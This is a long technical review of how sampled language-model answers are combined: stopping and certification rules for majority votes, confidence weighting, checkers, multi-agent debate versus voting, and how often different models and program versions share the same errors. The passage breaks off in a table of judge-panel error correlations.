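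The main part of the rule works like a bet on the target against its closest rival. The stake starts at 1. A vote for the target multiplies it by $1+\lambda$, a vote for the rival multiplies it by $1-\lambda$, and any other vote leaves it unchanged. After $N_r$ votes for the target and $N_a$ for the rival, it stands at

$$(1+\lambda)^{N_r}(1-\lambda)^{N_a}$$

If the target is no more likely than the rival, the stake does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 60 is at most 1 in 60. The rule averages over several values of $\lambda$ because the best one depends on the unknown probabilities. It also computes a lower limit on the target's probability and an upper limit on the probability of any answer not yet seen. Each limit has a 1-in-60 chance of error, which brings the total chance of error to 5%. The rule certifies the target when the stake has reached 60 and the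 lower limit exceeds the upper limit. The second condition matters with few samples because an unseen answer could still have a probability of about 35% after 12 samples, compared with about 6.6% after 100.

On ER-REASON, a set of emergency-room decisions, the rule certified Qwen3-30B's answers at least 98% of the time, after about 12 samples on average. In a simulation with more scattered answers, it certified an answer within 512 samples 93% of the time and needed about 234 on average. When Ota and colleagues deliberately named the runner-up as the target, the highest rate of false certificates was 5.2%, which is within sampling error of the limit.

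As Ota and colleagues state, the certificate concerns the modal answer, not the correct one. On a hard question, the rule can therefore certify a wrong answer without making any statistical error. The certificate also assumes independent samples, and *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) questions what it controls when samples are correlated. Choosing the target answer after seeing which one leads would break the guarantee, so the user needs a separate pilot sample to choose it.

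Other rules do without a named target, usually at a price. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, test whichever answer currently leads against the runner-up and against all other answers combined. They estimate the samples needed for an error level $\varepsilon$ as roughly

$$\frac{2(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

At the 5% level, this is about 60 samples if the top two answers have probabilities of 60% and 30%, and about 540 if they have 50% and 40%. In the simulation with scattered answers, this rule almost never certified anything, even with 2,048 samples, because the leader had to beat all the others combined. The rule in Mouzouni's *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) cannot stop before 53 samples at the 5% level, so it saves no samples for someone who planned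 to draw ten. The test in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) certifies the first answer shown to have more than half the probability. A reward model sets the size of the test's bets, so a bad one delays the certificate but cannot make it invalid. The paper reports higher accuracy than CITE with fewer tokens on average.

Mouzouni estimates how often the most common answer is correct by taking questions with known answers, counting those on which the most common answer is acceptable, and dividing by the number of questions plus one. The result ranged from 66.5% for GPT-4.1 nano on MMLU to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA. The estimate is an average for a model and a type of question, so it doesn't identify which individual answers are wrong.

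### Spending more samples on close questions

With many questions and a fixed total budget, a user can also move samples from settled questions to close ones. Feng and colleagues work out the best division for someone who knows each question's $m$, the rate in their formula for the error after $x$ votes, $e^{-mx}$. One more sample lowers that error by about $me^{-mx}$. In the best division, this benefit has the same value $\lambda$ for every question that receives samples, which gives

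$$x = \frac{\ln m - \ln \lambda}{m}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.001, a question with $m = 0.5$ gets 12 samples, one with $m = 0.1$ gets 46, and one with $m = 0.01$ gets 230. Questions with $m$ below 0.001 get none, since samples reduce the error more on other questions. Under the assumptions behind the earlier square-root law, the average error then falls as $1/x$, so halving it takes twice as many samples instead of four times as many.

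In practice nobody knows $m$ in advance. Feng and colleagues propose Blend-ASC, which starts with few samples and ranks all the questions by how uncertain their leading answers are, once using the Beta probability above and once using a more cautious score. It gives the next sample to the question with the lowest combined confidence, and shifts weight from the first ranking to the second as the budget runs down. No question can receive more than 16 times the average number of samples.

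At a temperature of 0.8, Blend-ASC matched a plain vote over 64 samples while using an average of 6 to 26 samples per question, depending on the model and test. Overall, it used 6.8 times fewer samples on average at that temperature and 3.1 times fewer at a temperature of 1.0. Feng and colleagues tested only questions where the model's most common answer was correct. On hard questions, where that answer is wrong, the method would presumably reach the wrong answer sooner, so it reduces the number of samples voting needs without raising the accuracy voting can reach.

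### Weighting votes by confidence

A weighted vote can change the winner. In the version that Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, use for comparison, the model judges whether each of its own answers is true, and the probability it gives to "true" is that sample's confidence $c_i$. Each answer's score is then the sum of the weights of its samples:

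$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_i \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)\,\tilde{c}_i, \qquad \tilde{c}_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/T}}$$

$T$ controls how much confidence counts. Suppose that in the bike-trip problem three samples give 40 miles with a confidence of 0.5 each, and two give the correct 25 with a confidence of 0.9 each. At $T = 0.5$, 25 wins by about 12.1 to 8.2 before rescaling. At $T = 1$, 25 narrowly loses. When $T$ is very small, the most confident sample determines the answer, and when it is very large, the result is the same as in a plain vote. Marina and colleagues cite an average reduction of more than 40% in the number of samples needed for the same accuracy.

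Confidence can also help decide when to stop sampling. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adapts the Beta rule so that confident samples count for more. Like the other stopping rules, this version mainly saves computation. On three models and two mathematics tests, it cut computation by 18% to 41% compared with plain counting. Accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points in five of the six comparisons and rose by one point in the other.

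All of this depends on confident samples being right more often than others on the same question. As described earlier, the letter probabilities on GPQA did not meet this condition. In experiments by Komiyama and colleagues, picking the sample with the highest "self-certainty", a measure of how sharply the model's token probabilities favour a few options, was no better than picking at random.

Komiyama and colleagues weight models instead of samples. Each sample comes from model $i$ with probability $w_i$, so with unlimited votes the winner is the answer with the highest weighted average probability. For each problem, the weights that lead to the right answer form a region with flat sides. The best weights lie inside as many of these regions as possible, and standard optimisation software can find them. Drawing 70% of samples from GPT-OSS-20B and 30% from Phi-4-reasoning raised accuracy with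 unlimited votes on AIME 2025 from 90.0% to 93.3%. The gain came from one problem, number 30, where the correct answer, 240, is Phi's most common answer. In 106 of 165 three-model combinations, weights learned on AIME 2024 did at least as well on AIME 2025 as the best single model.

### Ranking and reading the samples

In an example from Marina and colleagues, a model asked who wrote *Intensity* answered Stephen King in 47 of 99 samples and Dean Koontz, the actual author, in 42, so the right answer narrowly lost the vote. Their method, RISC, scores the candidate answers with a small ranking model trained on questions with known answers. The ranker uses five features: the answer's length, its votes relative to the leading answer's, how close its meaning is to the average of all the answers, whether any reasoning step strays from the rest of its chain, and how many intermediate steps the chains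 behind the answer share. Closeness in meaning alone would still favour King, so the ranker would have to rely on other features to pick Koontz.

RISC was more accurate with 18 samples than a plain vote with 99 when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was tested on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things that are often obscure. RISC chooses among existing answers, so it can beat a vote over the same samples only by returning some correct minority answers. On MATH-500 it was only competitive with the other methods, which suggests that its features are most useful for recalled facts.

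A language model can also read the candidates and choose one. Komiyama and colleagues compared several such methods on AIME 2025, with five samples per problem from GPT-OSS-20B. The same model was the judge and read the last 5,000 characters of each chain of thought.

| Method of choosing among five samples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Perfect choice (coverage) | 91.0% |
| Vote | 85.4% |
| Judge compares answers in pairs | 82.9% |
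| Judge reads all five at once | 81.3% |
| Three reward models | 79.8% to 80.0% |
| Random choice | 76.3% |
| Highest self-certainty | 75.8% |

These figures have margins of error of about two points. The judge was given all the answers but was less accurate than a majority vote. With samples from a stronger Qwen model, two reward models scored 89.4% and the vote scored 88.8%, a difference too small to mean much.

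Training may improve on this. *The Majority Is Not Always Right* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which Komiyama and colleagues cite, uses reinforcement learning with checkable answers to train a model to combine several solutions. Showing that such a model recovers minority answers would require reporting its accuracy separately on questions where the vote is wrong and at least one sample is right, because a higher average could also come from fixing close votes.

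Writing an answer from several samples doesn't always require training. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) describes a method that draws several chains of thought and then writes one answer token by token, favouring tokens that are likely after all of the chains. This is useful for programs, because an ordinary vote on them tends to split. With small Qwen models, the method gave the best results of those compared on programming tests and came close to a plain vote on mathematics. It aims to draw each answer in proportion to its probability raised to the power $K$, the number of chains combined. With $K = 2$, probabilities of 60% and 40% become 69% and 31%. As $K$ grows, the most probable answer takes all the probability, so on a hard question where that answer is wrong, the method approaches the same wrong answer as a vote.

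### Checkers

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so one valid proof among thousands of failed attempts is enough. The formal statement may still differ from the intended problem. Unit tests check programs in a similar way, by running them on chosen inputs. When Brown and colleagues used such tests on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

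Tests can reject correct programs and accept wrong ones. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 programming problems in another set rejected solutions listed as correct. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests gave different results when run again on the same code, though the overall results were similar without these problems. Repeated sampling makes it more likely that a wrong program will pass. If each wrong program has a 2% chance of passing, the probability that at least one of 250 passes is 99.4%.

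Suppose a checker accepts every correct sample and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. If each sample is right with probability $p$, an accepted sample is right with probability

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

For $p = 1\%$, the proportion of accepted answers that are right is 91% if $f$ is 0.1%, but only 17% if $f$ is 5%. Taking more samples produces more accepted answers without changing this proportion. Mouzouni found that a language model approved between 38% and 94% of the wrong answers it saw when asked once whether each was right. Even if $f$ were 38%, less than 3% of accepted answers would be right in this example.

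A weak checker can still help if the vote is restricted to the answers it accepts. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 20%, a wrong one has 50%, and the checker always accepts the correct one. The correct answer then wins the filtered vote as long as the checker accepts the wrong one less than 40% of the time. The result depends on the acceptance rate for that particular mistake. A judge model may accept a convincing mistake almost every time, and running it again does not remove this bias.

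### Parallel attempts run by a provider

When a commercial product runs several attempts in parallel, the provider decides how many to run and how to choose among them. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) studies stopping rules in this setting, where a faithful provider generates exactly as many answers as the rule requires. A provider that charges per token has a reason to generate more, and a customer who sees only the final answer can't count the samples.

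A product description that mentions parallel attempts but not the selection method also omits much of what determines accuracy. With the same five samples from GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy ranged from 76% to 85% across the practical methods in the table above.

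## Agents that read one another's answers before voting

Most of the methods described so far choose among finished samples. In a debate, the agents read one another's answers and may revise their own before the vote, so they can reach an answer that none of them gave at first.

### The debate protocol

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) describe the usual procedure in *Debate or Vote*. Several agents, often copies of one model, first answer the question independently. These answers are ordinary samples, and a vote over them would be self-consistency. Each agent then receives the question again, along with the other agents' latest answers, and gives an updated answer. The agents revise at the same time, so none sees another's revision from the current round. After a fixed number of rounds, a vote over the last set of answers decides the result.

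Debate designs differ in which answers each agent reads. In a decentralized debate, every agent reads all the other agents' answers, and in a sparse debate, each agent reads only some of them. In a centralized debate, one agent reads all the answers and writes the updated one. If five agents each revise twice in a decentralized debate, they write 15 answers, while a vote over their first answers needs only five. They also have to process one another's text before each revision.

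### What an exchange does to the vote

Recognising a correct solution can be easier than finding one. In the bike-trip problem, an agent that forgot the second stop and answered 40 may notice the omission when it reads another agent's calculation, 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. If enough agents correct their answers this way, the group gets a hard question right, which extra independent samples can't achieve.

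Once agents have read one another's answers, their final answers are no longer independent, so the margin bound doesn't apply to them. If five agents each independently answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, a vote over their first answers is right 83.7% of the time. If they all then adopt the answer of one agent picked at random, the vote is unanimous but right only 70% of the time. If they all adopt the majority's answer instead, each agent's accuracy rises to 83.7%, but the result of the vote doesn't change. A debate can therefore make individual agents more accurate without improving the vote. To beat a vote over the first answers, a debate has to turn wrong majorities into right ones more often than it does the reverse.

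### Five agents on seven tests

Choi and colleagues compared debates among five agents with a vote over the same agents' first answers. The seven tests covered arithmetic, grade-school math problems (GSM8K), medicine and formal logic questions from MMLU, commonsense questions, choosing a plausible continuation of a text (HellaSwag), and judging which chatbot reply people preferred (HH-RLHF). The table gives average accuracy.

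| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Decentralized debate, 2 / 3 / 5 rounds | 73.8% / 71.1% / 70.5% | 69.3% / 67.9% / 67.6% |
| Sparse debate, 2 / 3 / 5 rounds | 73.3% / 72.2% / 71.6% | 69.9% / 67.9% / 67.5% |
| Centralized debate, 2 / 3 / 5 rounds | 65.5% / 66.1% / 66.7% | 60.9% / 60.5% / 56.7% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The vote had the highest average accuracy for both models, even though it used the least compute of the multi-agent methods. Longer debates were less accurate in all but one setting, and centralized debates did worse than a single agent.

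For Qwen, the vote's lead over the best debate setting comes entirely from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other six tests, the debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. For Llama, the vote beat the best debate setting on six of the seven tests. In a smaller check with Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the best debate 94.0%, and they tied on HellaSwag. Debate beat a vote on medicine, 84.2% to 82.4%, when the agents had different personas, such as doctor and psychologist.

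### Why expected accuracy stays the same

To explain these results, Choi and colleagues model each agent as holding a weight for every possible answer. The weights define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities. The agent draws a set of probabilities from this distribution and then uses them to draw an answer, so its overall chance of giving an answer equals that answer's share of the total weight. When the agent reads the other agents' answers, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent, including itself, that gave that answer.

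Suppose the total weight is $A$, the correct answer's share is $p$, and the agent reads $n$ answers from agents with the same beliefs. On average, $np$ of those answers are correct, so the expected new share is

$$\frac{Ap + np}{A + n} = p$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. An individual debate can move towards the truth or away from it, but these movements cancel out on average.

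This result concerns a single agent's belief, and the accuracy of the group's vote can still change. In an example with two possible answers, five agents each start with a weight of 3.5 on the correct answer and 1.5 on the wrong one, so each is right 70% of the time. If four of their first answers are correct, the weights become 7.5 and 2.5, and every agent's chance of being right rises to 75%. If only two are correct, it falls to 55%. The average over all cases is still 70%, but a vote after this exchange is right 81.3% of the time, compared with 83.7% before it. The vote becomes less accurate because the first answers shift every agent's chances in the same direction, and voting can't average out a shared shift. If the agents start at 30% instead, voting hurts accuracy, and the exchange undoes part of that harm by raising the vote's accuracy from 16.3% to 18.7%.

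Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat over the rounds, as the model predicts. Qwen's arithmetic results fit that prediction less well. After three rounds of decentralized debate, the vote was right on only 67% of questions, while a single agent was right on 81%. Individual accuracy could have stayed near 81% only if almost every correct vote was unanimous and almost every wrong vote was split three to two. More likely, the debate made individual agents worse at arithmetic.

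The paper also tests changes to the protocol that should favour correct answers. In one, an agent keeps its answer if it agreed with the previous round's majority. In another, the agent adopts the majority answer with 30% probability and otherwise writes a new one. With Qwen, both changes raised the average for decentralized debate, by about three points to roughly 76.3% with two rounds, and by about five points to 75.2% and 75.8% with five. Both changes make the debate more like a vote, but neither reached the 76.9% achieved by voting without debate.

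An oracle version, which uses the answer key to lock in an agent's answer as soon as it is correct, reached 82.9% after five rounds. Because each agent gets new attempts until one succeeds, any perfect checker would produce some of this gain even without a debate.

### Counting answers or weighing arguments

The martingale result depends on agents treating all answers they read as equal votes. If they could recognise good arguments, correct answers would have more influence and expected accuracy would rise.

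Agents respond to some extent to how many others hold an answer, even without seeing their reasons. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) cites several experiments in which models changed their answers more often when they saw other agents' positions. But the number of agents holding each answer does not explain all the changes. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) studied debates among 23 open-weight models and found that answers changed from wrong to right in 7.6% of all cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. In a martingale, the two rates would be equal on average.

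Agents could produce this difference by following the majority without weighing any arguments, as in the example above. Following the majority is a harder way to explain how groups abandoned a wrong majority, which groups of identical models did in 42.9% of cases and mixed groups in 63.7%. Across ten mixed groups, voted accuracy rose from 84.6% before any exchange to 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed flat. Expected accuracy was therefore not constant for these models.

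Some of that gain may come from answering again. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compares debate with a control in which each agent revises its own answer without seeing the others'. Both beat a single first answer by a wide margin, but on a selection of hard MMLU questions, revising alone was at least as accurate as debate for all three models tested.

Newer models may also be less likely to change their answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had versions of GPT-5.6 and two open-weight models debate 50 opinion questions on political and social issues. The agents expressed strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when told to be friendly, and in 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. Yet 92% to 97% of final choices matched the initial ones. These questions have no correct answers, so the result does not show whether the agents would also keep a factual answer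 when given a good argument against it.

Agents could also tell one another how confident they are. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that expected accuracy rises if agents give more weight to confident answers and confident answers are more often right. They trained two small models to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 and to use the confidence of others. They also drew ten first answers instead of five and started the debate from the five that differed most. The full method beat a vote on every test, by 0.2 to 7.1 points. But it used extra samples, training and several rounds of debate, so the result doesn't show that debate is the better use of a fixed budget.

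### Debate and voting at equal cost

Ferreira and colleagues compared three agents that each answered and then revised twice, nine generations in total, with a vote over nine independent samples from the same model.

| Test | One agent | Debate | Vote over nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

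Only the difference on CommonsenseQA is larger than chance would explain. Debate took 1.6 times as long as voting. The two methods generated about the same amount of text, but debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total because agents had to read one another's answers. Averaged across 80 teams, debates among different models also scored 1.0 point lower than votes over nine samples from the same models.

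Giving debating agents three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 7.3 points compared with a debate without personas, and more varied personas lowered it less. Playing a role probably distracts small models from the question, since the loss was smaller for more capable models.

Ferreira and colleagues also found an error that could have affected other comparisons. The text of a debate grows with every round, and for five models that write long reasoning, it filled the context window, the most text a model can process at once. The agents then returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. Before the researchers corrected this, debate appeared 1.8 points worse than voting, and afterwards the difference was 0.1 points.

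*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate beat voting only slightly on average, because many wins and losses on individual questions largely cancelled out. Using debate only on the questions it helps could produce a larger gain, but this requires identifying them in advance. Statistics from three initial votes identified questions on which debate would do no harm, but not those on which it would help.

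### Tasks on which coordination beats a vote

The strongest evidence for coordination comes from checking mathematical proofs. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses a proposer to look for specific errors in a proof and a validator to judge, with up to 16 votes, whether each proposed error is real. The comparison method asks a model up to 64 times whether the proof is valid and combines the judgments.

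*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives results for GPT-OSS-120B on three sets of proofs. The table shows the share of invalid proofs that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones.

| Set of proofs | Vote over 16 judgments | Proposer and validator | With a specially trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
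| FirstProof-Eval | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With equal token budgets, counting all the text read and written at every stage, dividing the roles did at least as well as voting at every budget tested. The advantage probably comes from asking the model about a suspected error instead of the whole proof. A model may overlook an error every time it judges the whole proof, but recognise it once it is pointed out. More votes on the whole proof can't fix that, although the validator still uses votes to judge the suspected error.

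The size of the advantage is uncertain. Each set has only 35 to 50 valid proofs, so the 5% limit allows one or two wrong rejections. The comparison also uses the settings that did best on the test itself at each budget, and the divided method has more settings to choose from. Differences of 15 to 32 points are probably too large for this to explain fully.

Debate beat voting in *MADIAVE* (2025), which deals with product attributes that a listing implies but doesn't state. Two GPT-4o agents debating over five rounds, ten calls in total, reached 87.9% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for a vote over ten calls and 85.7% for a single answer. But five agents debating over two rounds, also ten calls, reached only 86.2%, less than the vote. Matching the number of calls also doesn't quite match the compute, since debating agents have more text to read.

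*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) compared accuracy with computation for 34 configurations on MMLU-Pro and BBH, two collections of reasoning questions. As computation increased, self-consistency stopped improving while multi-agent methods continued to gain, particularly on harder tasks. One efficient method was a mixture of agents, in which a model reads several independent answers and writes a combined one. It worked best with more parallel answers than successive rounds of combining them. The multi-agent gains and the proof-checking result both suggest that coordination is most useful where extra votes add little accuracy. Ferreira and colleagues used mostly easier tests, which may be why they found no such advantage.

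*MAESTRO* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the vote with a central agent that picks one candidate answer and shows it to the other agents before they try again. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this scored 59.2% on MATH, compared with 56.3% for ordinary debate and 51.3% for self-consistency. Training the central agent raised the score to 62.9%. The method adds communication and also changes how the answer is chosen, so the improvement doesn't show how much the communication contributes.

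### Independent and coordinated agents on longer tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested teams of agents on tasks that require many actions, such as searching the web or repairing software. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, giving each team the same total computation limit as a single agent. In some teams the agents worked independently, in some they debated, and in some a coordinator assigned work and checked the results. The table gives average success rates for five of the six tests. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the relative changes in the paper.

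| Test | Single agent | Independent agents | Debating agents | Agents with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 60.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | about 56% | 66.4% | 62.1% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 44.4% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 33.2% | 28.2% |

On the sixth test, which involves command-line tasks, independent agents scored 35.0%, a single agent 34.4%, and coordinated agents 27.8%.

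Independent agents did worse than debating ones on all five tests in the table. This is not evidence against voting, because the independent agents' outputs were joined together without a vote or comparison. Each member of a team also had less computation than a single agent working alone.

A financial analysis can be split into parts, such as company filings and news, that several agents can research at once. Even independent agents gained about 20 points on this task, so most of the improvement came without communication. In the Minecraft task, each step depends on the previous one, so splitting it up created messages and extra work without saving time.

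Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and coordinated agents by a factor of 4.4. These figures estimate the extra work caused by errors, based on the text the agents produced. The rate of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Their rule that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time is also tentative, because the effect behind it is no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for similarities between results on the same test.

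### Agreement on false claims

Communication can also move a whole group towards a falsehood. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters changed their confidence in a claim when given another agent's confidence in it. The claims included facts, popular misconceptions (such as the idea that goldfish have a three-second memory) and open questions. Dhayalkar used more than 73,000 measurements to fit a rule for how each model updates its confidence, then used that rule to simulate groups of 10,000 agents.

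Groups of four models became confident in false claims: Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Gemma-3 with 4 billion. After an exchange, the two smallest became more confident by about the same amount whether a claim was true or false, so they were agreeing regardless of the evidence. In the simulations, even small shifts added up over 30 rounds. If most agents start with the right answer, this drift can reverse the majority while making the group look more certain.

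Dhayalkar also ran real groups of 12 agents for eight rounds. Their average confidence in false claims ended at 73% for Qwen2.5-7B and 79% for Gemma-3-4B, compared with 14% for Llama-3.1-8B. Changing which agents were connected to each other changed the final confidence by at most 11 points. In some simulations, up to a tenth of the agents stayed 95% confident in the claim throughout, whether it was true or false. This changed the group's average by at most 15 points and mainly kept the group from reaching agreement.

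The agents in these experiments started with assigned opinions and exchanged confidence levels in short messages, without the full reasoning of a normal debate. The real groups discussed only four claims, two of them false, so the results may depend on which claims were chosen. Across all fifteen misconceptions, single exchanges made Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B slightly less confident on average, although their groups ended up believing the false claims. Models also changed their confidence when asked again without any message from another agent, so communication doesn't account for all of the drift.

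## How often different models make the same mistakes

A panel of different models can do better than repeated samples from one model only if its members fail on different questions. Software engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s. Installing three copies of a relay protects against random faults, but this kind of redundancy doesn't protect against bugs in a program, because every copy contains the same ones. N-version programming was meant to solve this by having separate teams write the program from one specification, running all the versions side by side, and using the majority output. The expected benefit depends on the assumption that programs written independently also fail independently.

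### The 1986 experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million more random tests and compared 241 output values per test with those of a reference program.

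Each program version was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. If the versions had failed independently at their published rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight versions failed at once. A shared university doesn't explain this, since version 3, from Virginia, failed on 94 of the 97 tests that version 25, from Irvine, failed.

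About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not in arithmetic of limited precision. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that such faults occur because some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or because testing catches the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. They did not blame the specification.

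They concluded that a vote's reliability can't be calculated from the versions' separate failure rates, but they didn't conclude that voting is useless. A vote among all 27 versions would have been right on all one million tests, because at least 19 versions were right on each test. However, a team of three that included versions 3 and 25 would have lacked a correct majority on at least 94 tests, which is hardly better than version 25 did alone.

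### Programs written by language models

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five agent systems and asked each model to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
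|---|---|---|
| Versions accepted | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per version in a million tests | 702 | 387 |
| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if independent | about 127 | 115 |

Most of the agents' shared failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Models from different companies made this mistake, in programs written in different languages. Some other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to compare angles.

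Ron and colleagues also formed every possible team of three and took a majority vote. Average failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a team. This comparison overstates the benefit because one bad program accounted for over half of all failures. Without it, the average program failed about 173 times. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made. The teams that failed at all averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419, so the remaining failures look like a single fault that many programs shared.

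Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs in five languages for 224 contest problems of medium difficulty, and discarded programs that failed basic tests. A vote over five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Changing the prompt or the programming language helped much less than changing the model.

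They also report that failures coincide more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. Their score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. But the score equals the error correlation multiplied by the square root of the number of tests minus one, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests. The larger number of tests accounts for most of the difference, so the higher score is weak evidence that difficulty makes programs fail together.

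### Agreement on the same wrong answer

A program either passes or fails a test, but when a question has several possible wrong answers, it also matters whether the models that get it wrong choose the same one. Wrong votes spread across several answers are less likely to outnumber the votes for the correct answer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest measurement of how often models make the same mistakes. The researchers used the recorded answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer to the questions both got wrong.

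| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60.0% |
| Expected from random choice among wrong options | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Extra agreement if from the same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Extra agreement if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

The last two rows come from a regression that estimates each effect with the others held fixed. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which has details of the models' design, a shared base architecture added another 7.6 points. On Helm, accuracy had a far larger effect than company. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer errors but agree more often on the ones they still make.

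Some models that appear different may be nearly identical. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so a panel containing both would in effect have counted one model's vote twice. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

Models can agree on wrong answers even more often on specialised material. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The vote often missed the correct answer because the wrong votes were concentrated on one option.

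Different models can give the same wrong answer even when each model's samples mostly agree. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 GPQA questions and found that their shared wrong answers appeared in about 85% of GPT-4.1's samples and 78% of Claude's. All four models were wrong on six of the questions. These counts are small, and at least one of the comparisons with chance was not statistically significant.

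Models' errors are most correlated in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula for effective votes, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Some of this correlation is unavoidable because the forecasters are predicting the same outcomes. Two forecasters who both give an event a 60% chance are off by the same amount whatever happens, even if 60% was the best possible forecast.

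### Nine judges and about two votes

Developers often use language models as judges to label data or grade other models' answers, and combine several judges in the hope that their errors cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much the errors cancel out in a panel of nine models from seven companies: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek.

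On the main dataset, MNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The reference answer is the most common label among 100 human annotators. Kohli drew 1,000 items, equally from those with low, moderate and high human disagreement. Kohli found similar numbers of effective votes using the same procedure on two similar datasets, SNLI and AlphaNLI, and on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two replies.

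| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
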